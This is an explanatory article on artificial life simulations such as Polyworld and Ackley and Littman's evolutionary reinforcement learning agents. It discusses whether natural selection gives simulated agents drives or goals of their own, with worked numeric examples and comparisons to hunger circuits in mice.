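# Evolved survival drives in artificial life simulations

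## How agents live, starve and reproduce in a simulated world

Artificial life researchers study living systems by trying to build something like them in software, robots or biochemicals. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986. One of its standard tools is the simulated ecology, a computer world in which many agents compete for food, die and reproduce. Each agent is a small bundle of data. Its body may be no more than a position, a size and a few other numbers, and it usually has a brain, an artificial neural network that turns inputs into actions. It also has an energy budget, a store of simulated energy that rises when the agent eats and falls when it acts or thinks. When the store reaches zero, the agent dies and the program deletes it. Agents that live long enough to breed pass on their genes with small changes, and after a few hundred generations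 the population may behave quite unlike the original one. Early worlds held a few hundred agents at a time, while some recent ones hold more than 60,000.

Evolved agents often seem to be trying to stay alive. For example, they head for food or speed up when something attacks them. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, lies behind that appearance, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the simulated worlds work.

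### Evolution in a computer

In a simulation, a genome is a string of values that specifies an agent. Inheritance means only that the program copies all or part of that string into the agent's offspring. Mutation changes a few of the values at random. Crossover takes part of the string from one parent and the rest from the other. Suppose two parents have the eight-bit genomes 10110010 and 01101100. Crossover after the fourth bit gives the child 10111100, and a mutation in the last bit changes that to 10111101.

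This kind of variation has no direction until something determines which genomes get copied. In the classic genetic algorithm, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that decides which agents reproduce. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a program that starts with random genomes, scores each one, lets the high scorers leave more offspring, applies crossover and mutation, and returns to the scoring. The program may discard the worst half of the population each round or assign offspring in proportion to the score, but in both cases the experimenter has decided in advance what counts as doing well. Karl Sims bred his well-known virtual creatures of 1994 this way, with scores that, according to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), rewarded specific behaviours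 such as moving forward or following a target.

In selection by survival, nobody writes a fitness score, and genes spread only because their carriers live and breed. Mitchell and Forrest call this kind of fitness "endogenous", since it emerges from everything that happens to an agent during its life, and contrast it with the "exogenous" fitness function an engineer writes. Holland's Echo is a very simple case. Forrest, in *Ecological Modeling with Echo*, explains that agents there may copy themselves whenever they have gathered enough resources to replicate their genome, and that nothing else measures their fitness. When a score rewards eating, a population of eager eaters is mostly evidence about the score, whereas in a world without a score the eaters are there because the lineages that failed to eat died out.

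Change across generations also differs from learning, which happens within one lifetime and alters the brain but not the genome. What an agent learns is normally lost when it dies. Learning can still affect evolution indirectly, and Mitchell and Forrest describe a demonstration of this by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual was a network with 20 possible connections, and exactly one of the 2^20 (about a million) on-off settings was correct. A gene could fix a connection as on, fix it as off, or leave it open. Individuals had 1,000 tries at guessing the open ones, and those that found the answer sooner scored higher. Evolution found the correct setting only when individuals could guess, and it eventually produced individuals with every connection correctly fixed from birth, although no individual passed on its guesses. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Because of it,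 an observer can't tell from an evolved agent's behaviour at a given moment whether the agent learned it or inherited it.

### Need, drive and valence in a hungry mouse

The everyday word "hunger" covers several things that experiments can separate. A need is a condition an agent requires to go on existing, whether or not anything in the agent registers it. A mouse without food has an unmet need. A drive is an internal state that registers an unmet need and changes behaviour to meet it. In mice, the AgRP (agouti-related protein) neurons of the hypothalamus fit this description well. Fasting makes them fire and feeding quiets them, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*.

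Drive can arise without need, and it can fall while the need remains. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* reports that mice already full eat voraciously when experimenters switch on their AgRP neurons. In a fasted mouse, these neurons fire less at the first cues of food, before the animal has made up its deficit. Unlike a drive, a reflex is a fixed link from stimulus to action that does not depend on need. An animal that ate whatever touched its mouth, whether starving or full, would be feeding by reflex.

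Functional valence is an internal signal that marks states as good or bad and steers action or learning. There is decent evidence that mice have one. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice came to prefer a food that experimenters offered after stimulating their AgRP neurons. A single pairing was enough to make them overeat it later. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* describes part of the mechanism. Activity in these neurons increases the dopamine response to food but not to a non-food object or a drug. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work by making food attractive or by making its absence unpleasant. The review *Obesity* describes one group's finding that activating them is highly rewarding as long as food is available, and another's proposal that it is aversive when there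 is none.

Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness that a creature consciously experiences. The experiments on mice measure what the animals eat, prefer and learn, and how their neurons respond. Most people assume that a starving mouse feels bad, and they may well be right, but that conclusion requires a further argument. The argument has much less support for a simulated agent, because the agent shares no anatomy with humans.

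### Polyworld's genes and brains

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld is a good model case because it combines nearly all of these features and its rules are public. Yaeger built it at Apple Computer and described it in 1994 in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. The world is a flat plane where food grows at random places, and barriers sometimes cross it. The larger simulations of the time held over 300 agents with up to about 200 neurons each, and took about a week to run 500 generations.

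Every gene is eight bits long and sets a value somewhere between a minimum and a maximum that the experimenter specifies. For size, the rule is

size = minimum size + (gene value ÷ 255) × (maximum size − minimum size)

To continue the invented example, suppose sizes run from 1 to 3 and the program reads the gene as an ordinary binary number. The child's gene, 10111100, equals 188, which gives a size of about 2.47. A mutation in the last bit barely changes the size, but one in the first bit lowers the value to 60 and the size to about 1.47.

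Eight genes set an agent's size, strength, maximum speed, green colouring, life span, the fraction of its energy that it gives to a child, its mutation rate and its number of crossover points. The rest set how many neurons in the brain serve each colour of vision, how many groups of internal neurons there are, how densely the groups connect, and how fast each kind of connection learns. With four internal groups, 2,146 genes are enough for a brain of up to 185 neurons, whereas an earlier version that stored every connection separately needed 40,000 genes for 200 neurons. In the later design, the program chooses the strengths of individual connections at random, then exposes the new brain to visual noise for a while before birth. Because nothing an agent learns after birth changes its genome, Yaeger calls evolution in Polyworld "purely Darwinian, not Lamarckian".

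An agent's brain receives visual input, a random number and the current level of the agent's health-energy, the store that keeps it alive. Vision is the richest of these inputs. At each step the program draws the scene from the agent's position, takes a single row of coloured pixels from just above the middle of the image, and feeds it to the visual neurons. Food is green. An agent looks bluer the more strongly its mating neuron fires and redder the more strongly its fighting neuron fires, so other agents can in principle see what it is about to do.

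Every brain in Polyworld receives its agent's energy level, a measure of need, as an input, but Yaeger did not specify how the brain should use it. He attached no meaning to the internal neurons or their connections, and evolution could leave the energy signal with no useful effect on behaviour.

Seven output neurons control the seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing (which narrows or widens the field of view) and lighting (which changes the brightness of the front of the body). Eating, mating and fighting each begin only once the action's neuron passes a threshold. To eat, an agent must overlap a piece of food, and it takes in energy in proportion to the activation of its eating neuron. To reproduce, two agents must overlap and both must be attempting to mate, whereas an agent can attack another that is not trying to fight.

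Between input and output the arithmetic is plain. Each neuron adds up the activations of the neurons that feed it, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. Then the connections change by a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (receiving neuron's activation − 0.5) × (sending neuron's activation − 0.5)

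The value rises if both neurons are above 0.5 or both are below it, and falls if one is above and the other below. With an invented learning rate of 0.1 and activations of 0.9 and 0.8, the change is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.012. The genome can set a learning rate to zero, which leaves that pathway hardwired.

Polyworld's learning rule has no term for energy gained or lost. An agent that comes across food by chance does not become more likely to repeat what it just did, unless the correlations among its neurons happen to push that way. The rule therefore has no built-in functional valence, whereas in some other designs agents inherit a component that scores their situation. Any evaluating signal in a Polyworld brain would have to have evolved from ordinary connections.

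### What it costs to stay alive

All seven actions cost energy, eating included, and so does having a brain. For each time step the program works out

energy spent = strength × (sum of each action's activation × that action's cost + neural cost + fixed drain)

The energy an agent's brain uses grows with its number of neurons and connections. Every agent also loses energy at a fixed rate, whatever it does. Size and maximum speed also affect energy use, and strength multiplies the total, typically by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Big, strong agents do better in fights, and big ones can store more energy, but small, weak agents use less.

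As an invented example, suppose that an agent's activations, multiplied by the energy rate for each action, come to 0.8 for moving, 0.1 for turning and 0.2 for eating, with none for other actions. Adding 0.3 for the brain and a fixed 0.1 gives 1.5. An agent with a strength of 1.5 multiplies that total by 1.5 and uses 2.25 units of energy a step, so with a store of 450 it starves in 200 steps if it finds no food. With a strength of 1 it would last 300. If the stronger agent stood still, it would use only 1.05 a step and last about 428 steps, but it would lose most of its chances of meeting food or a mate. Yaeger puts the average life span in his larger runs at about 500 steps and the time to a first offspring at about 100. The invented agent might therefore just manage to breed using only its store, but it could not live an ordinary life span without eating.

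Each agent in Polyworld has two energy stores, health-energy and food-value-energy. Eating fills both, and acting and thinking drain both. An attack drains only the victim's health-energy, and an agent dies when its health-energy reaches zero. Its remaining food-value-energy determines how much its carcass is worth as food. With a single store, predation would make little sense, because killing an agent would also destroy its food value. If an agent has 300 in each store and an attacker drains all its health-energy, the carcass is worth 300. An agent that starves without being attacked has drained both stores roughly together, so its carcass is worth little, though the experimenter can set a minimum value for any carcass.

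Reproduction also takes energy. Each parent gives up a fraction of its remaining health-energy, and the child starts life with the sum of the two contributions. In early versions parents gave up nothing, so each birth added energy to the world. Some populations evolved to live off this added energy, because selection acts on the rules as written, including the programmer's mistakes.

### How far survival alone does the selecting

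Random genomes rarely produce competent agents, so a population made only of random agents would die out before evolution got started. Yaeger therefore gave Polyworld a start-up phase, in which the program adds a new agent whenever the population falls below a set minimum. The new agent may be random, the child of two agents from a list of the fittest so far, or occasionally a copy of the best agent so far. Fitness here is a hand-written score that rewards eating, mating, living out the full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and moving. Once the agents mate often enough to replace themselves, the additions stop and, Yaeger writes, "there is no fitness function except survival".

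That is true after the switch, but a population that went through the start-up phase descends partly from agents that the program chose because they ate, moved about and kept reserves. If its members still do those things, survival has preserved the habits but may not have produced them. Some runs never needed the score, because the first random population already contained enough agents able to sustain themselves. Those runs are the best evidence that survival alone can produce such habits. Yaeger's descriptions of what evolved do not separate these runs from the others, and they cover only the successful simulations, leaving out the populations that never learned to sustain themselves.

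The score could also remain in use after the start-up phase. For *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), which goes back to a 2006 conference, Griffith and Yaeger capped the population at 300 to save computing time. A strict cap would have blocked new births, so when two agents tried to mate in a full world, the program killed the agent with the lowest score to make room. The paper also calls evolution in a self-sustaining population purely natural selection, which does not fit very well with killing agents according to a programmed score.

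Yaeger and his collaborators evidently came to see this as a problem. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns dropped both the killing rule and the breeding from a list because the score might bias the results. Instead, every action uses more energy as the population nears its upper limit and less as it nears the lower one, where agents may also get extra time to live. The program still computes the score, but only as information for the experimenter. The experimenter's influence remains in the founding population, which consists of hand-designed agents that tend to run towards green things and away from red ones. These founders cannot keep up their numbers unless they evolve, but selection starts with agents that already approach green. It is hard to judge how much this head start matters. Griffith and Yaeger, who used similar founders,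 report essentially the same results from random genomes, on a much less predictable timescale, but they still had the old score running in the background.

The later version adds a proper control. Yaeger and colleagues first ran ten simulations normally, for 30,000 steps or about 400 generations each, and recorded every birth and death. They then reran each one in "lockstep" mode. Whenever an agent had died in the original, the program killed a random agent in the copy, and whenever two had mated, it bred two random ones. This kept the number and timing of births and deaths the same but cut the link between behaviour and survival. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) compares where the agents ended up. Under natural selection, they had mostly settled in the food patches by about step 4,000, roughly in proportion to the food there, but in lockstep they never did. The paper also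 reports a run that bred agents for a written score, the complexity of their neural activity. Complexity rose to about three times the usual level, and most of the agents began spinning in tight circles and ignoring food. One such run is weak evidence about written scores in general. The lockstep comparison is much stronger evidence, and because both sets of runs began with the same founders, it is hard to attribute the feeding behaviour to the founders' design or to random drift.

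Newer systems still have the start-up problem. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) simulates a world of cells, each with its own network. A cell dies when its energy reaches zero or its hunger reaches 150, and the energy each cell uses rises steeply once the population passes 800. When a species is down to three members or fewer, the program lowers each member's hunger by up to 8 points and adds a little energy. This subsidy does not depend on how well a cell behaves, but it gives the rarest cells easier conditions than the rest.

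"Only survival selects" is roughly right for the best-controlled Polyworld runs but needs qualification almost everywhere else. Even where it holds, it describes how genes spread and leaves open what they have produced in the agent. Suppose an agent in one of those runs is losing health-energy. Its brain receives its energy level and a patch of green on the left as inputs, and it turns left and eats. Selection may have given this agent a goal of its own, so that low energy counts as bad for it and it acts to correct that. Or selection may only have kept a link from green to turning that would work the same way in an agent with a full energy store, and nothing was ever at stake for the agent.

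## The case that selection gives agents goals of their own

The best argument that evolved agents have goals is based on learning. An agent that never learns can rely on inherited links between what it senses and what it does, but one that learns from experience must keep some changes in its behaviour and drop others, so it needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. If no experimenter wrote that standard, the agent presumably inherited it from ancestors that lived long enough to breed while using it. A population of learners that evolves under threat of death should therefore develop functional valence, and its members should treat as good roughly what kept their ancestors alive.

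### Why at least one standard must be innate

Batali and Grundy (1996) make the first half of this argument in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They begin with the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that animals repeat the movements that bring them pleasure and benefit. Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1898 is much the same idea. Batali and Grundy object that "pleasure-giving" and "beneficial" are different properties. Pleasure is not a property of the world that an animal can detect, so a species must first evolve the tendency to take pleasure in what helps it reproduce. They call the mechanism that makes this evaluation a "motivation system".

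An agent can learn which actions to repeat by checking their results against an evaluator. If the agent also learned that evaluator, it needed a second one to identify which changes to the first were improvements, and if it learned the second, it needed a third. The series has to stop somewhere, so at least one evaluator must have been in place before any learning began. For example, people learn to value money because of what it buys, but a baby probably doesn't have to learn to like sweetness.

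Batali and Grundy add that selection should make innate evaluators accurate. An agent whose evaluator favours harmful actions will learn to perform them, and so will be less likely to pass on the genes that specify the evaluator. Faster learning makes this worse, because the agent reaches the harmful behaviour sooner.

The regress argument is sound for agents that learn from the results of their actions, but not all learning works that way. Batali and Grundy write as if any learning that modifies behaviour needs an evaluation to guide it, but Polyworld's Hebbian rule, which ignores energy gained or lost, is a counterexample. A defender could reply that Hebbian changes help an agent only if evolution has arranged its wiring suitably, so the evaluation happened across generations. That may be right, but the individual agent would still lack the evaluator that the claim about goals requires.

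The argument also leaves open who supplies the standard. Batali and Grundy point out that in Hinton and Nowlan's model of guessing networks, the experimenters decided how fit each network was and when its guessing had reached the answer and should stop. A better test needs agents that learn from results in a world where nobody scores them.

### An agent with two networks

Ackley and Littman built such a world in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) to find out whether learning could occur with natural selection as its only feedback. Their method is called Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning in which a signal of success or failure makes the preceding action more or less likely. The experimenter usually supplies this signal, but in their method each agent produces its own.

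Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes the set-up, in which agents live on a grid with plants, predators and hiding places. An agent dies if its energy falls too low or a predator kills it. Once it has enough energy, it can copy its genome, with occasional mutations, and two agents near each other can also produce a child by crossover. Only survival and reproduction determine which genes spread. An agent can only move one step at a time north, south, east or west, and it eats by stepping onto food.

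Each agent has two neural networks that receive the same inputs, including what the agent can see and how much energy it has. The action network chooses the next step, and the evaluation network produces a single number that rates how good the agent's present situation is. The genome fixes the evaluation network's weights for life but sets only the starting weights of the action network, which learning then changes. As in Polyworld, offspring inherit none of the learning. Mitchell describes the evaluation network's weights as representing "innate goals and desires inherited from the agent's ancestors".

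The genome is 336 bits long, with four bits for each of 84 weights. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the system and published a full specification, with the same number of weights, in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents have 28 inputs. Twenty-four give the nearness of each of six kinds of thing (empty ground, wall, plant, tree, carnivore and fellow agent) in each of four directions. The other four are health, energy, whether the agent is in a tree, and a constant. Each input has one weight for each of three outputs, which makes 84 weights. Two of the outputs belong to the action network, and their on-off combinations encode the four directions. The third belongs to the evaluation network.

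At every time step the agent evaluates its situation and compares the result with that of the step before:

learning signal = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

If the signal is positive, the learning rule changes the action network to make the agent more likely to repeat its last action in a similar situation. If the signal is negative, the rule makes that action less likely. The updated network then determines the agent's next action.

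### One step near a plant and a carnivore

In the 2026 version, agents see four cells in each direction. The input for a visible object is 1 when it is adjacent and falls linearly to 0.5 at the edge of view. An agent with a plant two cells to the east and a carnivore three cells to the west therefore receives an input of 0.83 for the plant and 0.67 for the carnivore.

The weights here are invented. Suppose the agent inherited a weight of +2 for plants and −3 for carnivores, and everything else it senses adds 0.5. The total is 2 × 0.83 − 3 × 0.67 + 0.5, or about 0.17. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total), converts this to an evaluation of 0.54. The agent then takes a step, and the carnivore moves one cell towards it.

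| | Plant input | Carnivore input | Total | Evaluation | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.54 | |
| After a step east | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.08 |
| After a step west | 0.67 | 1.00 | −1.17 | 0.24 | −0.30 |

A step east therefore becomes more likely in this kind of situation and a step west less likely. In one of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's designs, only the sign of the signal matters. After a success, the program applies the change up to 20 times, stopping when the network produces the same action again by itself. After a failure, it does so until the network produces a different action. They took this rehearsal from the original system.

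If a mutation changes the carnivore weight from −3 to +3, a step west raises the agent's evaluation from 0.985 to 0.992, so the agent learns to approach the animal that is trying to eat it. The two agents have the same learning rule and differ only in one inherited number, and the mutant's line will probably die out soon. Nothing in the program states that carnivores are bad, but after enough deaths most surviving agents should have a negative carnivore weight. If an artificial agent can have a goal of its own, rather than one a programmer gave it, avoiding carnivores is a good candidate.

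On the next step east, the agent moves onto the plant and eats it, and the plant disappears from view. If the evaluator scored only how near things are, its output would drop from 0.62 to 0.18 and the agent would learn not to eat, so the evaluator must also score the agent's energy. Suppose the agent's energy store is 40% full, the plant fills it, and the weight on energy is +5 (with its effect already included in the 0.5). The energy gained by eating then adds 5 × 0.6, or 3, to the total, and the evaluation rises to 0.82. If the store had already been full, the same meal would have lowered the evaluation from 0.97 to 0.82. With these weights, a meal counts as good for a hungry agent and slightly bad for a full one, much as food appeals more to a fasted mouse than to a sated one.

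Ackley and Littman made it relatively easy for evolution to produce a good evaluator. Batali and Grundy complain that the evaluator receives health and energy as inputs, and these quantities decide which agents die and which reproduce. Putting a positive weight on each is already most of a good evaluator. The designers also built the evaluation network and connected its output to the learning rule as reward or punishment, so evolution only had to choose the weights. The system can therefore show that selection finds sensible weights for an existing evaluator, but not that selection would produce an evaluator in agents that began without one. The argument from learning seems to imply this stronger claim. The mechanism also does not require agents to feel anything, and Batali and Grundy say that cognitive terms apply to models this simple only as metaphors.

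### How much selection added

Ackley and Littman compared how long five kinds of population lasted before going extinct. The first had both evolution and learning, the second had only learning, and the third had only evolution, which Midler and Vazquez (2026) compare to freezing the brain's synapses at birth. Agents in the fourth had fixed random weights, and those in the fifth ignored their inputs and wandered at random. Each kind had 100 runs, which ended at extinction or after a million steps.

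Evolution and learning together did best, but only slightly better than learning alone. Evolution alone did surprisingly badly, with about 60% of populations extinct by roughly step 1,500. That was hardly better than fixed random weights and considerably worse than random wandering.

Ackley and Littman speculated that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function". Mitchell explains that the learning-only runs had no reproduction, mutation or crossover, so every agent's evaluation function had random weights. Ackley and Littman supposed that the initial population often included a good one by luck, and that learning then produced a good action function.

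The specification of the 2026 version makes that easier to believe. In it, an agent that walks into a wall loses a tenth of its full health, while its view hardly changes. Any evaluator with a positive weight on health will rate the collision as bad, and if weights are random, about half the founders will have one. About a quarter will have positive weights on both health and energy. These estimates are crude, because 26 other weights also affect the evaluation and will often outweigh those two. Still, getting two signs right is much easier than setting 56 action weights so that the agent goes the right way in every situation.

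Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, partly because the original study reported no measures of uncertainty and omitted many of its settings. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy, stopped each trial at 2,000 steps because their hardware was limited, and again recorded how long the population lasted.

| Strategy | Mean steps | Median steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
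|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,014.6 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 | 799 | 133 |
| Random walking | 863.8 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 836.9 | 748 | 92 |

The figures agree with the original on the main points, though fixed random networks now beat random walking. The paper's description of its survival curves puts learning alone among the worst strategies, which does not match its own table. Adding evolution to learning gained 61 steps, or 6%. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 40 to 81 steps if the trials are treated as independent, so the gain is real, but it is small enough to be a problem for the view that selection gives these agents their goals.

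The problem depends on which evaluator the learning-only agents had. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define the strategy as learning without evolutionary inheritance and do not say how they set the evaluation weights. If they followed the original, the weights were random. The learning-only agents would then still have had functional valence, since an internal signal marked situations as good or bad for them and steered their learning, but selection over many generations would not have shaped that signal. The result would therefore not challenge the argument's claim that learning needs an evaluator, but it would weaken the claim about where a good evaluator comes from.

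This weakens the case less than it seems to, because selection also acted in the learning-only runs. Founders whose evaluators favoured carnivores presumably died early, so most of those left after a few hundred steps would have had better evaluators. This was a single round of selection by survival, without inheritance to build on it. A population lasts as long as its last member, so even a few lucky founders could raise the average survival time.

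Learners may also last longer simply because they change their behaviour, and so don't repeat the same mistake until it kills them. In that case, what the evaluator favours hardly matters. A simple control would keep the learning rule but replace the evaluator's output with random noise. If those populations also lasted about 1,015 steps, the evaluators in the learning-only runs were doing nothing useful. Neither comparison included such a control.

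Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried a different kind of brain, a short list of if-then rules with graded conditions that learning can adjust. With learning alone, populations of these agents lasted 1,149.1 steps on average, 74 more than the neural populations that had both learning and evolution. Changing how an agent stores its behaviour therefore helped more than adding evolution to the neural design. Adding evolution to the rule-based learners raised their mean by 128 steps, to 1,277.1, a larger gain than it gave the neural learners. The 6% figure comes from one kind of network and shouldn't be taken as a general measure of what selection contributes.

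### Whether 2,000 steps is long enough

Selection acts over generations, and a trial of 2,000 steps may not contain many. In the 2026 version, a full store holds 100 units of energy and each step uses 0.3, so an agent that starts full can take about 333 steps without eating. It needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 doing so. One plant supplies 100, so a lucky agent could reproduce soon after its first meal. If a typical generation took 100 steps (the real figure could be much higher or lower), a full trial would contain 20 generations, and the median trial with evolution and learning would end after about nine. By comparison, Polyworld's populations took thousands of steps to settle in the food patches, even though they started from hand-designed founders.

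The cut-off also hides how long the most successful populations could have lasted. Any population still alive at step 2,000 was counted in the mean as having lasted exactly 2,000 steps. Evolution and learning together left 479 such populations, 38% more than the 347 left by learning alone. The 6% gain in the mean therefore probably understates the benefit of evolution, though by an unknown amount.

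Population lifetime is an imperfect measure of selection. Selection favours genomes that leave more copies, which may not help the population last. An agent that breeds whenever it can uses half of a full store each time and adds another agent that eats from the same supply of plants. Evolution could spread that habit, working as it should, and still shorten the population's life. This might partly explain why evolution alone did worse than random walking, although neither study tests the idea.

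The reimplementation precisely measures the first few generations, but the claim that selection builds goals is about what happens after many more. The evidence for that claim comes from a single population in the original experiment.

### The population that kept going

Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far past the million-step limit, then asked which genes had mattered for survival at different stages. Mitchell gives the run's length as almost 9 million generations, but she probably meant time steps, since she dates the changes within the run in steps.

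Ackley and Littman took their method from biology. Mutations are equally frequent in every part of the genome, so if some genes hardly change for a long time, it is probably because agents with altered versions left few descendants. Biologists call such genes functionally constrained. Ackley and Littman tracked the genes that affected how an agent evaluated plants and those that affected how it acted towards them. They had also inserted genes that coded for nothing, as a control. These changed fastest, as expected, because nothing depended on them.

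For the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating plants changed more slowly than any others. This is the best evidence in the experiment for the view that selection gives agents goals. The control genes show how quickly a gene changes when its content makes no difference. The evaluating genes changed more slowly than these, so an agent's inherited standard about food must have affected whether it left descendants. During this period most agents apparently had to learn to approach plants, and an agent with the wrong standard learned the wrong behavior. The evidence comes from one population, which the experimenters chose because it had done well, so the result may be peculiar to it.

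After about 600,000 steps the pattern reversed. The genes for evaluating plants became more variable, and the genes for the action network's starting weights became the stable ones. Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents that valued plants learned to walk towards them and survived. Over many generations, mutations could then produce an action network that approached plants from birth, and agents born with one didn't have to spend time learning. Unlike the shift in Hinton and Nowlan's model, this one happened without a written fitness score. Watson and Wiles, in *The rise and fall of learning*, report a clear Baldwin effect in another population of neural networks, where the learning rate evolved, so the effect doesn't depend on Ackley and Littman's particular design.

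The effect helps explain why the population lasted so long, but the same change also removed the pressure that had kept the evaluator accurate. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define it as a well-adapted inherited action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection.

Suppose a mutation turns the plant weight in the earlier example from +2 to −2. In an early generation, an agent with that mutation would learn to avoid plants and would probably starve. In a late generation, the agent inherits action weights that make it approach plants from birth. Its evaluator punishes each approach, and learning slowly weakens this behaviour, but the agent may well eat and breed before the harm is serious. Its child inherits the original action weights, unchanged by learning, and the faulty evaluator. The mutation can therefore spread, and others like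 it can accumulate. Each generation then begins life competent and gets worse with experience. Ackley and Littman partly attribute the population's eventual extinction to shielding.

Shielding seriously complicates the claim that selection gives agents goals of their own. Every agent had an evaluator, the only part of its brain that marked anything as good or bad, and for a long period selection kept it roughly in line with what the agents needed. Later agents still walked towards plants and would have looked to an observer as intent on food as their ancestors, but in some of them the evaluator may have been marking food as bad.

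## The case that survival behaviour needs no inner drive

Late in the run of Ackley and Littman's long-lived population, agents walked towards plants because they had inherited action weights that made them do so, even where their evaluators had come to rate food as bad. A sceptic about evolved goals can argue that this is normal for evolved agents. Selection acts on what an agent does, since only its behaviour affects whether it eats, dies or breeds, so any wiring that produces the right behaviour can spread. Often the simplest such wiring is a reflex, or an action that never stops. In a world with plenty of food, an agent that always runs and always tries to eat may do as well as one that senses hunger and looks for food.

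Sceptics argue from parsimony that an observer shouldn't credit an agent with a drive if something simpler would produce the same behaviour. Polyworld adds an evolutionary reason to expect simple wiring, because every neuron and connection there uses energy. An agent with an elaborate system for tracking its own hunger would use extra energy at every step, and in an easy world it might gain nothing from doing so.

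### Braitenberg's vehicles

The best-known illustrations of this argument are in the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*, which Yaeger names as an inspiration for Polyworld. Braitenberg imagined small machines with sensors wired straight to motors. The simplest has one sensor and one motor. The next has two of each, and its behaviour depends on whether each sensor drives the motor on its own side or the opposite side, and whether the signal speeds the motor up or slows it down.

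Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.6 and the right sensor reads 0.4. If a sensor's signal speeds up a motor, the motor runs at the sensor's reading, and if the signal slows the motor, it runs at 1 minus the reading. The numbers are invented, but the four designs and the descriptions are Braitenberg's.

| Wiring | Left motor | Right motor | What the vehicle does | Braitenberg's description |
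|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, speeds up | 0.6 | 0.4 | Turns away and calms down at a distance | A coward |
| Crossed, speeds up | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
| Same side, slows down | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp and stops, facing it | Loves the lamp |
| Crossed, slows down | 0.6 | 0.4 | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away and leaves | An explorer |

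Braitenberg then gave a vehicle four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and teasingly told his readers that they would have to admit it had "a system of VALUES". He had also warned them that there is "nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

That safeguard disappears once the wiring evolves. In his review *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts how someone later in the book copies the vehicles carelessly, leaving out any that have destroyed themselves or left the lab. Nobody designed the copies, so nobody knows in advance how they work. Braitenberg held that it is easier to build a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature has done it. For example, two different wirings in the table turn the vehicle towards the lamp with the same motor speeds, so an observer who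 saw only the turn could not tell which wiring was responsible.

### Joggers, cannibals, edge runners and dervishes

Polyworld's successful runs kept producing a few simple ways of life. Yaeger calls them species because of how their members behaved, although he had not compared their genes.

The "frenetic joggers" appeared in an early world without barriers, where an agent that left on one side came back on the other. They ran straight ahead at full speed, "always wanting to mate and always wanting to eat". They bumped into food and each other often enough to sustain themselves, and they dominated that world until the run ended.

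Blind running works only where there is enough food. Suppose a jogger uses 2.25 units of energy a step, like the stronger agent in the earlier energy example. It clears a path 2 units wide, moves 1 unit a step, and lives where there is one piece of food per 100 square units. It will find food about every 50 steps, using 112.5 units of energy in between. If each piece provides 150 units, the jogger has 37.5 to spare, some of which can go to its children. With half as much food, it finds a piece only about every 100 steps, uses 225 units in between, and eventually starves. The agent is the same in both worlds, so its success in the first is largely due to the food supply. Yaeger found that populations flourished in energy-rich worlds and languished in energy-starved ones.

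The experimenter's choice of what to reward may also partly explain the joggers' behaviour. Polyworld's start-up score rewarded eating, mating and moving, among other things, and joggers do almost nothing besides these three.

The journalist Steven Levy wrote in 1992 of joggers that "constantly desire food and sex". Yaeger's own phrase is hardly more cautious, but elsewhere he puts "desire" in quotation marks and explains that he means a neuron's activation level. In that sense, a jogger that always wants to eat is an agent whose eating neuron stays above its threshold. In a mouse, by contrast, feeding quiets the AgRP neurons. A signal that never changes can't register a need, so if the joggers' eating neurons really were always on, that counts against Levy's use of "desire".

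The "indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. They were most common in the early versions, where parents gave up no energy to produce a child, so a lineage could in principle have continued without eating as long as each generation bred before it starved. Once Yaeger made parents supply the child's energy, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where agents with poor motor skills tended to collect.

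When Yaeger removed the food that corpses normally leave behind, these "cannibal" colonies still emerged. He concluded that their main benefit was a ready supply of mates, and in a talk entitled *PolyWorld* he called "cannibal" somewhat of a misnomer. The test shows what kept the behaviour going over generations, but not what happened in an individual brain. It still gives a reason for caution about inferring motives from behaviour, because the obvious motive, food, was wrong even as an account of the benefit.

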